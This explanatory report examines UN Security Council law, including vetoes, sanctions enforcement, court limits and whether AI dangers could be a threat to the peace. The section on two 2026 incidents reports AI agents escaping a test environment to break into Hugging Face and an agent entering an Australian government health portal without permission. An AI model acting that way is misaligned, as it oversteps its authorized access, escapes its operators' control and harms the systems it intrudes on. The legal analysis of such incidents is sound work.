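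A veto's effect on an existing measure depends on whether the measure has an end date. Peacekeeping missions and expert panels usually have one, so a veto of their renewal can close them. Many sanctions do not, so any permanent member can keep them in force indefinitely by vetoing their removal.

The General Assembly can take up a matter that a veto has blocked. It adopted a procedure for this, known as Uniting for Peace, in November 1950, after the Soviet delegate's return had ended the Council's action on Korea. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly considers the matter immediately and can recommend collective measures, including armed force in the last two cases. If the Assembly is not in session, a majority of UN members or any nine Council members can call an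 emergency special session, to meet within 24 hours.

The Council's request for an emergency session of the General Assembly is procedural, so a veto cannot stop it. On 27 February 2022, two days after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Ukraine, the Council called an emergency session by 11 votes to 1, with Russia voting against and 3 members abstaining. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw.

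Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly had no power to force it to. Uniting for Peace works best when the states concerned are willing to cooperate. After Britain and France vetoed draft resolutions on the Suez crisis in 1956, the Assembly created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, and Egypt agreed to host it. Britain and France withdrew, mostly because of American financial and diplomatic pressure.

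Since 2022, every veto has also been meant to lead to a debate in the General Assembly. Liechtenstein led the effort behind resolution 76/262, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 April 2022. The Assembly's president must call a meeting within ten working days of a veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the same situation. The resolution also invites the Council to send the Assembly a report on the veto at least 72 hours before the meeting. The country that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to explain itself. As of Security Council Report's March 2026 study, all the vetoing countries had chosen to speak.

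France, the United Kingdom and the United States co-sponsored the resolution, but this was a smaller concession than it looks. Russia had just blocked action on its own invasion of Ukraine, and France and the United Kingdom had not used a veto since 1989. Many American vetoes concern Israel and the Palestinians, which the Assembly was already discussing in an emergency session.

The Assembly debated the space veto on 6 May 2024, the Iran vetoes on 1 October 2026 and the Western Sahara veto on 10 November. At the October debate, China's representative blamed the deadlock over Iran on American policy. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said such meetings "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action". There is little sign that the debates deter vetoes. The peak year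 for vetoes, 2024, came after the rule took effect, though nobody can know how many there would have been without it.

### Is the veto worth its cost?

At the San Francisco conference, the American senator Tom Connally told delegates that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy. The best argument for the veto today is that without it, nine members could order sanctions or force against Russia, China or the United States. Other states might refuse to carry out the order, which would weaken every later decision of the Council, or they might obey and risk a war between nuclear powers. The veto ends the confrontation at the vote, when the only harm is a diplomatic defeat. It also gives the most powerful states a reason to stay, and none of the five permanent members has ever left the UN.

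The best objection is that most vetoes have nothing to do with preventing such a war. Under Article 27, a permanent member can veto a request for a ceasefire or an aid convoy just as it can veto an authorisation of force. Permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies, although the 1945 bargain was about commitments they would have to carry out themselves. Of the 58 draft resolutions vetoed between 2000 and September 2025, Sievers and Daws list 18 on Syria and 19 on the Middle East and the Palestinian question. None of those 37 proposed military action against a permanent member.

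Defenders of the veto can reply that a resolution opposed by a great power would often have achieved little, and the space draft shows that they are sometimes right. But if a resolution cannot force a permanent member to do anything, that member has less need of a veto, since it can vote against the resolution and then ignore it, as states often do with Assembly resolutions. The danger of a great-power war justifies a veto over sanctions and force against the five permanent members, but not over appeals for restraint or help for civilians in other countries' wars.

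## What can the Council order, and who has to obey?

A resolution's legal effect depends on its wording and on which of the Council's powers it uses. The Charter sets out those powers roughly in order of strength, from fact-finding in Chapter VI to military action in Chapter VII.

| Articles | What the Council can do | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Investigate a dispute, or a situation that might lead to one | Establishes facts but settles nothing |
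| 36 to 38 | Recommend a way to settle a dispute, or the terms | States may refuse |
| 39 | Find an act of aggression, a breach of the peace or a threat to the peace | Opens the way to the measures below |
| 40 | Call for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire | Lawyers disagree on whether these are binding |
| 41 | Impose sanctions and other measures short of force | States must carry out what the Council decides |
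| 42 | Use force, or authorise states to use it | States may take part but need not |

### From investigation to force

Under Chapter VI, states in a dispute that could endanger peace must first try to settle it peacefully, by means such as negotiation, mediation or a court case. Article 34 lets the Council investigate any situation that "might lead to international friction", which is a low threshold. Any UN member can bring such a situation to the Council. If the Council thinks the danger is real, it can propose terms of settlement, which the parties are free to reject.

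To go further, the Council must make a finding under Article 39 of aggression, a breach of the peace or a threat to it. The Charter defines none of these terms. "Threat to the peace" is the loosest, and the Council uses it most, partly because it can do so without accusing anyone of an attack. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Council created in 1993, discussed the term in its *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). The judges thought that aggression was better suited to a legal test, and that a threat to the peace was "more of a political concept". They noted that the Council had long applied the term to civil wars, as in the Congo in the early 1960s and later in Liberia and Somalia. That breadth leaves room to argue about whether newer dangers, including AI, qualify.

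Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures to stop a crisis from getting worse before it decides what else to do. These measures do not affect either side's legal claims, and the ICTY's judges compared them to emergency police action. In July 1987 the Council cited Articles 39 and 40 when it demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq, which Iran accepted a year later.

Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. Its examples date from 1945 and include cutting trade, rail, postal, telegraph and radio links and breaking off diplomatic relations. The Council has since used its Chapter VII powers to freeze bank accounts, ban travel, set up criminal courts and, in resolution 1540 of 2004, require every state to pass laws against terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

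The Council can use force under Article 42 if it considers that measures under Article 41 have failed or "would be inadequate", so it does not have to try sanctions first. In practice it authorises willing states to use "all necessary means", as it did against Iraq in 1990, but does not require any state to send troops.

### What makes a decision binding

Under Article 25, UN members agree "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". This covers only decisions, so a paragraph that begins "Decides that all states shall" creates a legal duty, while one that begins "Urges" or "Recommends" normally does not. A single resolution often contains both kinds, and diplomats can spend days arguing over which verb to use.

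Article 25 is outside Chapter VII, and the International Court of Justice held in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that the article applies to the Council's decisions generally. The Court also held that whether a particular text is binding depends on its wording, the discussions behind it and the Charter articles the Council invoked. Sponsors who want a binding text usually add "Acting under Chapter VII" to remove any doubt.

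The Council can place a duty on all states or only some. A state that suffers unusual economic harm from carrying out sanctions on another country has a right under Article 50 to consult the Council about it, but the article does not guarantee compensation.

If a Council decision conflicts with another treaty, the decision prevails, because Article 103 places a state's obligations under the Charter above those under "any other international agreement". In 1992, the United States and the United Kingdom were pressing Libya to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya asked the International Court of Justice for protection, relying on an aviation treaty under which it could try the men itself. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council ordered Libya to comply. The Court then refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5, because the Council's order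 appeared to prevail over the treaty.

Article 103 ranks the Charter above other treaties, but it does not mention national constitutions or laws. This matters because most Council sanctions can only work through domestic law.

### From the Council to a bank account

Companies and individuals are not parties to the Charter, so when the Council orders an asset freeze, it binds states, and each state needs its own rule requiring banks to comply. The listing of Al-Goney Hamdan Dagalo in April 2026 shows how this works. Dagalo buys weapons and equipment for the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that his brother leads and that is at war with Sudan's army.

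The legal basis was resolution 1591 of 2005, in which the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of people who threatened peace in the Sudanese region of Darfur, and to refuse them entry. The Council left the choice of names to a sanctions committee on which all its members sit, so adding a name takes no new resolution.

The United States, the United Kingdom and France proposed sanctions on Dagalo and on three Colombians whom they accused of recruiting former soldiers to fight in Sudan, according to Reuters' *UN sanctions brother of Sudan's RSF leader, Colombian mercenaries* (2026). Arab News' *UN Security Council sanctions brother of Rapid Support Forces leader* reports that all fifteen committee members agreed. Sanctions committees work by consensus, so even an elected member can block a name on its own.

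Members can agree on sanctions within a week. The sanctions on four RSF commanders listed earlier in the year were proposed on 17 February and approved on 24 February, according to allAfrica's *UN Security Council Sanctions Four RSF Commanders Over Sudan Conflict* (2026).

On 28 April the committee published Dagalo's entry, with his aliases, date of birth, passport numbers and an address in Dubai. Banks depend on these details to identify the right customer, but some entries lack them. The United Nations' *Security Council 1591 Sanctions Committee Adds Four Entries to Its Sanctions List* (2026), which announced the February names, gives an alias and a nationality for the commander Gedo Hamdan Ahmed but no date of birth, passport or address, so a bank could easily confuse him with someone else.

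The UN notifies governments of each change to its sanctions lists in a diplomatic note. It also emails private subscribers, and Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council Committee concerning Libya Adds Vessel to Its Sanctions List* (2026) reproduces one such message. Companies can learn of a listing from these emails, but their legal duty comes from the law of the country where they operate.

Countries turn a listing into law in different ways and at different speeds. In the United Kingdom a listing takes effect automatically, and the government added Dagalo to its own list on 29 April. Hong Kong's leader can extend financial sanctions to a person by naming them in the official gazette (Security Bureau, *Gazettal of List of Relevant Persons under the United Nations Sanctions (Sudan)*, 2026). Pakistan issued an order, *S.R.O. 731(I) 2026* (Government of Pakistan, 2026), under a 1948 law. Japan's Ministry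 of Finance (2026) added the four names on 5 June, more than five weeks after the committee did.

The European Union took even longer to apply the UN listings. It applied those of the three Colombians on 7 May but Dagalo's only on 22 June, 55 days after the UN listing, through the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1393* (2026). The delay probably did little harm, since the EU had already sanctioned him itself in January, as Agence Europe's *EU sanctions seven warlords* reports. But a gap of several weeks gives a listed person time to move money if no earlier national sanctions exist.

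Firms carry out the last step. In Guernsey, a British dependency with a large banking sector, the financial regulator's *Sanctions Notice* of 30 April (Guernsey Financial Services Commission, 2026) required all businesses to check for any account or other relationship with the four people, freeze what they found and report it immediately. The freeze also covers companies that a listed person owns or controls. According to the committee's reasons, Dagalo has controlled Tradive General Trading, a front company that imported vehicles for the RSF. If he still controls it, a Guernsey bank with a Tradive account would have to freeze the account, even though all four new entries were for individuals.

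Firms that ignore these rules face their own country's courts. The BVI Financial Services Commission's *Sanctions Circular No. 30 of 2026* (2026), for example, reminded firms that a breach is a criminal offence in the British Virgin Islands. For a bank's compliance officer, prosecution at home is a far more immediate threat than action by the Council.

The Libya committee used the same method against a ship on 24 November 2026, when it listed the *Aegean* for a year under measures against illegal oil exports. The committee did not know which country's flag the ship flew, so it could not rely on a flag state to give the captain orders. But states must keep a listed ship out of their ports, stop their companies from refuelling it and block payments for its oil. The Council can therefore put pressure on an operator it cannot reach directly, if the operator needs services from companies in states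 that enforce the rules.

### Who checks, and what happens to a state that refuses

The Council creates sanctions committees under Article 29, which lets it set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs. The Council also appoints groups of experts to help monitor whether states carry out the sanctions (Kapoor, 2024, *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*). In late 2025 there were 14 sanctions regimes, each with a committee, according to a UN count reproduced by OpenSanctions, a public database of sanctions lists. Ten expert groups supported 11 of the committees.

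The experts interview witnesses, trace weapons and money, and report to the committee, often proposing new names for the sanctions list. Most work from their home countries, according to a United Nations (2023) fact sheet. They cannot search premises or compel anyone to testify, so they need governments to let them in and answer their letters. When Russia used its veto to end the panel on North Korea in 2024, the sanctions remained binding, but the Council lost the panel's reports on who was breaking them.

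Committees can keep working during political disputes. When the Sudan committee listed the four commanders in February 2026, its members had not agreed on a chair, so the Council's president signed the note to governments instead (United Nations, 2026).

A state that ignores a decision faces no automatic penalty. The committee can ask it for an explanation, and the experts can name it in a report. In January 2024 the experts on Sudan said there were credible accusations that the United Arab Emirates was sending weapons to the RSF through Chad, despite the arms embargo on Darfur. The Emirates denied it, and the experts could do no more than report. Dagalo's listed address is in Dubai, so the effect of his listing also depends heavily on the Emirati authorities.

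The Council can go further by adding sanctions, listing the officials responsible or authorising force. The General Assembly can also suspend a state's membership rights under Article 5, but suspension, like expulsion, needs the Council's recommendation. A permanent member can therefore veto either measure against itself or its allies. The Assembly has never suspended or expelled a member under these powers.

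The results have varied widely. South Africa stayed in Namibia until 1990, two decades after the Council declared its presence illegal. Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects in 1999, after seven years of sanctions that included a ban on international flights. Both cases suggest that binding decisions work slowly, if at all, against a determined government, and depend on other states keeping up the pressure.

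### What limits the Council?

Article 24(2) requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters that are essentially domestic, but this does not protect a state from enforcement measures under Chapter VII. No court has a general power to strike down a resolution. The International Court of Justice acknowledged in its Namibia opinion that it had no such power, but it examined objections to the resolutions in that case because its reasoning depended on those resolutions.

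The ICTY took the same approach in the case of Duško Tadić, its first defendant. The Council had created the tribunal under Chapter VII during the wars in Yugoslavia. Tadić argued that this was illegal because Article 41 lists economic and political measures but not courts. He also argued that a political body could not create a judicial one, and that the tribunal had done nothing for peace. The trial judges declined to consider whether the Council had acted lawfully.

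On 2 October 1995 the appeal judges decided that they could review the legality of the tribunal's creation, because a court has to know whether it has authority over the person in front of it. They accepted that the Council has wide discretion, but not that it is above the law. Its powers come from a treaty, and even a finding of a threat to the peace has to stay within the UN's purposes and principles. The judges then upheld the tribunal's creation. In their view, the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, and the one firm requirement is that a measure must not involve force. They reasoned that if the Council can act through states, it can also act directly through a body of its own.

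The Tadić ruling limits the Council less than its language suggests. The judges did not have to test the finding of a threat, because a war was plainly under way and Tadić had stopped disputing the point. They were also ruling on the legality of their own court, so they had an interest in the answer. The ruling widened the Council's options under Article 41 and left the limits on its power under Article 39 almost undefined.

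European judges imposed a more practical limit in the Kadi case. In October 2001 the Council's committee on Al-Qaida listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the EU froze his assets. Neither the committee nor the EU showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. He challenged the EU regulation, as did Al Barakaat, a foundation based in Sweden. Statewatch's *EU implementation of UN Security Council's terrorist list breaches fundamental rights* reports that they lost in 2005. The lower court held that EU states had to obey the Security Council, so it could review the regulation only against a few overriding rules of international law.

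The EU's highest court reversed this on 3 September 2008. According to the European Court of Justice's *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), EU courts can review such measures, and the Court annulled the freeze on both applicants. It found that the EU had violated their rights to a defence and to judicial review, and Kadi's right to property. It gave the EU three months to remedy the violations.

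The Court was careful to review only the EU regulation. Kadi remained on the UN list, and European governments still had a duty under the Charter to freeze his assets. If the EU had let the regulation lapse, those governments would have had to choose between breaking that duty and violating rights that their own courts protect. The judges avoided Article 103 by treating the EU's basic rights as something like a constitution, which no outside treaty can override. International lawyers can fairly object that this would let any group of states escape a Council decision by calling its own rules constitutional. But the Council had ordered penalties against named individuals without an independent hearing, whereas the Charter's drafters had been thinking about sanctions on states.

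The EU gave Kadi a summary of reasons and listed him again, and its courts ruled against that listing too. The committee took him off the UN list in October 2012. The Council had created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests from people on the Al-Qaida list. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council.

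People on other lists, including Dagalo, have a weaker remedy. They can apply to a UN office called the focal point, whose role the Council strengthened in July 2024, according to Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Sanctions*. The committee still makes the decision, by consensus, so any one of the governments that proposed a name can keep it on the list.

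## Can a danger from AI count as a threat to the peace?

Before the Council can order sanctions or force over AI, it must find under Article 39 that something threatens or has breached the peace, or that a state has committed aggression. It has never made such a finding about AI. The argument that it could has three premises: the Charter covers harm from any technology, the Council decides for itself what counts as a threat to the peace, and it has already applied the term to dangers that involve no army. All three are fairly sound, but they don't settle which dangers from AI would qualify. *Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026 by the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, lists this question among five gaps in the Council's approach to AI.

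### The Charter names no weapons

Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state without mentioning any weapon or method. The International Court of Justice relied on this in 1996, after the General Assembly asked whether nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. It found that the Charter's rules on force apply "to any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed" (quoted in Security Council Report).

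Governments have taken the same view of computers. Brazil argued in 2021 that the Charter's ban on force covers all weapons, including cyber operations, because the Charter doesn't name any. Its statement appears in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a collection of national positions kept by a cyber defence centre in Estonia. UN members have agreed by consensus that the Charter applies to what states do in cyberspace. The General Assembly made the same assumption in a December 2024 resolution on military AI.

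The Court's reasoning answers the objection that a treaty from 1945 cannot cover a technology its drafters never imagined. It helps less with loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop it. The Court was discussing force used by states. If a company's system escapes from a test and causes damage, no state has used force against another. To act under Chapter VII in that case, the Council would have to rely on the broader term "threat to the peace".

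### The Council decides what a threat is

Security Council Report describes the Council's findings under Articles 34 and 39 as political rather than strictly legal. In practice, the Council decides by vote whether something is a threat to the peace.

The Council's past practice is a better guide to what members would accept. *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations* (De Souza Dias, 2021), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, examined how the term "threat to the peace" might apply to cyberattacks. It found that even when the Council has stretched the term, there seems to have been at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence, or material harm to people, objects or the environment. It was unclear whether damage to data alone would be enough, though the Council could decide in future that it is.

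On that test, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon is a much easier case than one that copies a company's files. France relied on the easier kind of case when it brought frontier AI to the Council in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyber, biological and chemical attacks more accessible. The Council already treats the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to the peace, so France did not need a new category for those two.

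Russia had questioned a year earlier how AI, as an overarching theme, related to the Council's mandate. That was a fair question about AI in general. De Souza Dias makes a similar distinction for investigations under Article 34, which require a specific "situation". Ransomware in general, meaning software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, would probably not qualify, but a single attack or a series of them would. By the same reasoning, AI in general is not a "situation", but a particular AI system doing damage could be one.

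The Council has been less strict about this under Article 39. Since September 2001 it has treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace, wherever it happens and whoever commits it. So the Council could make a general finding about a class of AI dangers if its members agreed. Russia's objection is a reason to vote against such a text but does not show that the text would be unlawful.

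### How far the Council has stretched the term

On 31 January 1992 the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. In their statement, the leaders agreed that "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats to peace and security. Advocates of a broader role for the Council often cite that sentence, but the next one is less helpful to them because it leaves these problems to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies".

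The Council later took up several non-military dangers by name, and its wording varied a good deal.

| Year | Danger | Text | The Council's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | HIV/AIDS | Resolution 1308 | "may pose a risk to stability and security" |
| 2014 | Ebola | Resolution 2177 | "a threat to international peace and security" |
| 2020 | COVID-19 | Resolution 2532 | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" |
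| 2021 | Climate change | Draft by Ireland and Niger | None, because Russia vetoed the draft |

Of these, only the Ebola resolution contains the language of Article 39. The Council adopted it unanimously on 18 September 2014, and about 130 states co-sponsored it. By then the epidemic had killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa, and the presidents of the three worst-hit countries had asked the UN for help. Liberia and Sierra Leone were still recovering from civil wars, and Council members feared that the disease would bring back unrest.

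The Ebola finding also committed the members to very little, since the Council did not invoke Chapter VII and mostly urged states to send help and lift travel restrictions. Resolution 2177 is therefore a good precedent for calling a non-military danger a threat to the peace, but it gives little support for ordering anyone to act against one.

COVID-19 had killed about half a million people by 1 July 2020, when the Council adopted resolution 2532. Yet the Council described the pandemic with a weaker phrase than "threat to the peace", taken from Chapter VI of the UN Charter. It demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda and left the handling of the disease to others. Agreement had taken more than three months, largely because China and the United States disagreed about mentioning the World Health Organization. The death toll did not decide the wording. The United States blamed China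 for the pandemic, while the permanent members had no such quarrel over Ebola.

Lists of past "threats" can overstate how far the Council has gone. De Souza Dias, for example, includes HIV and piracy. But the Council found only that HIV "may pose a risk", and that piracy off Somalia was worsening a situation in the country that was already a threat to the peace.

The climate draft failed on 13 December 2021. Twelve members voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. More than 110 states had co-sponsored it. The sponsors mainly wanted the Secretary-General to build climate-related security risks into the UN's work on preventing conflict, and they proposed no sanctions or emission cuts. Russia and India argued that the subject belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every state has a seat.

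A draft on AI as a whole would invite the same objection, since the General Assembly has its own processes on AI. A draft about one AI system doing damage in particular countries would be more like the Ebola resolution, which concerned an outbreak with a known place and date, so it would have a better chance. But even a draft on a specific emergency can be held up if the permanent members blame each other for the emergency, as happened with COVID-19.

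### Two incidents in 2026

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In 2026 agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Nobody brought the Council a draft resolution about these incidents, but they are useful for testing the law because they are real.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion that it said an autonomous AI agent system had driven "end to end" (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its own models were responsible, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber agency, reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol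 and an internal prototype, and that OpenAI was measuring the limits of their hacking ability at the time. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The platform later counted about 17,600 actions over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

A private company's agents caused the incident during the company's own test, and nothing public points to a government's involvement. The agents barely crossed a border, if at all. Hugging Face has French founders and users all over the world, but its head office is in New York, so the incident was mostly a matter between two American companies. It did not meet Article 39's test, because the agents physically harmed nobody and the incident did not bring any states closer to violence. Even Article 34 is doubtful for this incident alone, since one country's police and courts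 could deal with it.

The case for an investigation is stronger if the Council looks at several incidents together, which de Souza Dias's reading of "situation" allows. Stanciuc mentions an earlier incident in May that also involved OpenAI's agents, and four cases in which models from Anthropic, another American developer, reached outside systems during tests. But a series of incidents would still need to carry some prospect of friction between states, and most of the victims have not been governments.

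In Australia, one was. That incident came first but became public later, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, enters a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieves public and non-public data |
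| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a weakness |

CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes what may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI took 83 days to notify the government, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after that.

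The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September, the day the Council met to discuss frontier AI. He expressed "extreme concern", and *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he complained OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, although investigations were continuing.

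Again the agent belonged to a private company, OpenAI, which had asked it only to do research. But this time the incident clearly crossed a border, because an American company's agent entered an Australian government system. Article 34 probably applies, since it requires only that a situation might lead to international friction. This is harder to call a "dispute", which requires one side to make a claim and the other to reject it. Albanese's complaint was about OpenAI, and Australia responded at home, with a taskforce and plans for an AI safety law in 2027.

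Australia and the United States are close allies, so the incident caused little friction. If a Chinese company's agent had entered the same portal and the company had said nothing for nearly twelve weeks, many in Canberra would have assumed it was spying. Whether an incident meets the test in Article 34 therefore depends partly on which countries are involved.

The incident in Australia did not meet the test in Article 39 either. According to OpenAI, the agent read files and settings and left a small test file behind. That is well short of the material harm the Council has looked for in the past, and nobody threatened force. The Council could still have declared a threat to the peace, and no court would have stopped it, but doing so would have opened the way to sanctions over a data breach. De Souza Dias questions whether the Council should make such findings where they would further politicise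 or militarise incidents.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council on 23 September that the agents' actions that summer "would be crimes if committed by a human". That is a fair description, but most crimes are a matter for the police, not the Security Council. Bengio also called the dangers "real and imminent", which is closer to what Article 39 requires. The Council does not have to wait for a disaster, because a threat concerns future harm. The incidents are good evidence that developers cannot always contain their systems, but much weaker evidence that violence or mass harm was about to follow. By contrast, people were already dying in large numbers when the Council made its finding on Ebola.

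### If the grid fails, people die or a state refuses to act

Suppose the agent in Australia had shut down part of the power grid. De Souza Dias argues that a cyber operation that shuts down a power plant could amount to an act of aggression, the most serious finding under Article 39. But aggression usually means one state using military force against another, which a company's accident is not. The Council has found a "breach of the peace" only in armed confrontations, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The remaining category is a threat to the peace, and a blackout alone would not normally qualify. Nobody went to the Council when a grid failure cut off power across Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

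A blackout becomes much more dangerous if the government blames a rival. In a submission in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, one government accepts that states could disagree about whether a disruption was an armed attack when nobody knows who acted or why, few people die and little is destroyed. An armed attack gives the victim a right to defend itself, so a wrong guess could start a war. If a runaway AI agent blacked out northern India during a border crisis with Pakistan, the Council could reasonably find a threat to the peace within hours, mostly because of what India might do next.

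Deaths would meet the test of material harm, but they might not be enough either. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, killed thousands of people. An American company, Union Carbide, owned most of the firm that ran the plant. India sued Union Carbide for compensation, and the Council never took up the disaster. The Council probably wouldn't take up an AI accident that killed as many people and then stopped.

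Ebola was different because it was still spreading and the governments concerned could not contain it. An AI system that kept causing deaths in several countries, and that its operators could not shut down, would resemble Ebola more than Bhopal. On the Council's existing practice, it would be a threat to the peace under Article 39.

The Council's clearest precedents are for a state that refuses to act after the Council has asked it to. In January 1992 it asked Libya to cooperate over the Lockerbie bombing. In March it found that Libya's failure to respond was itself a threat to the peace, although the bomb had gone off more than three years earlier. It made the same finding about Sudan in 1996, over suspects in an attempt to kill Egypt's president, and about the Taliban in 1999, over their shelter for terrorists including Osama bin Laden.

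A rule that the International Court of Justice set out in 1949 would suit AI well. In a case about mines off the Albanian coast, the court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. De Souza Dias applies this rule to hacking. After the SolarWinds attack, which the United States blamed on Russia, the two states could have had a legal dispute over whether Russia failed to prevent the attack, even if the Russian state had no part in it.

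A government does not breach this duty if it does not know what a company's agents are doing. But once a victim has told it and the agents continue, it can no longer claim not to know. The Council could then ask that government to make the developer stop the agents, and treat a refusal as a threat to the peace. This is the legally safest way to make a finding under Article 39, because the Council would not have to decide whether an AI system can threaten the peace by itself.

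Libya, Sudan and the Taliban had no veto, but the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and either government could veto a finding against itself. The method would be more useful against a country without a veto, for example if a group there used a downloaded model to attack neighbouring countries and the government refused to intervene.

### Cutting off networks and computing power

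If the Council found a threat, it would probably first consider measures short of force under Article 41. These include interrupting rail, postal, radio and "other means of communication". The last phrase easily covers internet connections, and Security Council Report notes that it has been used as a textual basis for measures against digital networks. The Council could, for instance, order every state to block traffic to and from a particular data centre.

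Computing power is harder to describe as a means of communication, because the chips that run an AI model do calculations. But Article 41 also allows the Council to interrupt "economic relations", and selling chips or renting out servers is trade. In addition, the judges in the Tadić case treated the measures listed in Article 41 as examples. If the Council ordered all states to stop their companies from supplying chips or cloud computing to a named developer, the order would legally be an ordinary trade sanction with an unusual subject. Each state would then have to impose it on its own companies, as it does with an asset freeze.

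A bigger problem with network cuts is that they harm everybody else. *Wavering resolutions*, a report by the digital rights group Access Now, quotes the UN Secretary-General's 2020 warning that lack of internet access had posed "a direct risk" to people's ability to save their own lives and livelihoods. Disconnecting a whole country to stop one AI system would be very hard to justify. Disconnecting one data centre is easier to justify, though hospitals and banks may be using it too. Stopping the sale of new chips harms fewer bystanders, but it does nothing about a system that is already running.

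Article 42 covers action "by air, sea, or land forces". On a narrow reading, this excludes cyber operations, because a computer network is not in the air, at sea or on land in the sense the drafters meant. Security Council Report also sets out a broader reading, based on the article's purpose, under which the Council may authorise any forcible action needed to restore peace, including cyber operations.

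The broader reading is more convincing. The article describes who carries out the action, and in many countries military cyber operators belong to the army, navy or air force. The Council's usual wording, "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures", also doesn't specify the methods. If an operation only switched software off and damaged nothing, the Council might be able to treat it as a measure short of force and use Article 41 instead.

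The Council used such wording in March 2011, when it authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. American officials reportedly considered opening the campaign with a cyberattack on Libya's air defences. They chose to bomb the defences instead, partly to avoid setting an example for Russia and China and partly because they had little time to prepare a cyberattack. Article 42, on any reading, allows the Council to authorise the bombing of a data centre, so it would be odd if it did not also allow a less destructive way to switch off the computers.

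## How has the Council handled nuclear, chemical and biological weapons?

The Council has dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for eighty years. Its first attempt to control them, in 1946, began with an American proposal that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for building an atomic bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Council's eleven members and Canada. The Soviet Union had agreed only on the condition that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. As the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out, this let the Soviet Union block any commission action it disliked.

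Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented the American plan on 14 June. His speech, given in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb fuel, and license and inspect all other atomic activities. Any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

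Baruch took most of this from an earlier American report, which had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. He added penalties for five offences, including possessing a bomb and seizing one of the authority's plants. He also insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was that he thought a country could build a bomb in a year or less if it seized a plant on its own territory, rather than the several years it would need from scratch.

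Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban nuclear weapons first and discuss how to check the ban afterwards. The veto would stay. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working.

The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the veto over punishments was the only major point in dispute. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. But the commission could only make recommendations, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

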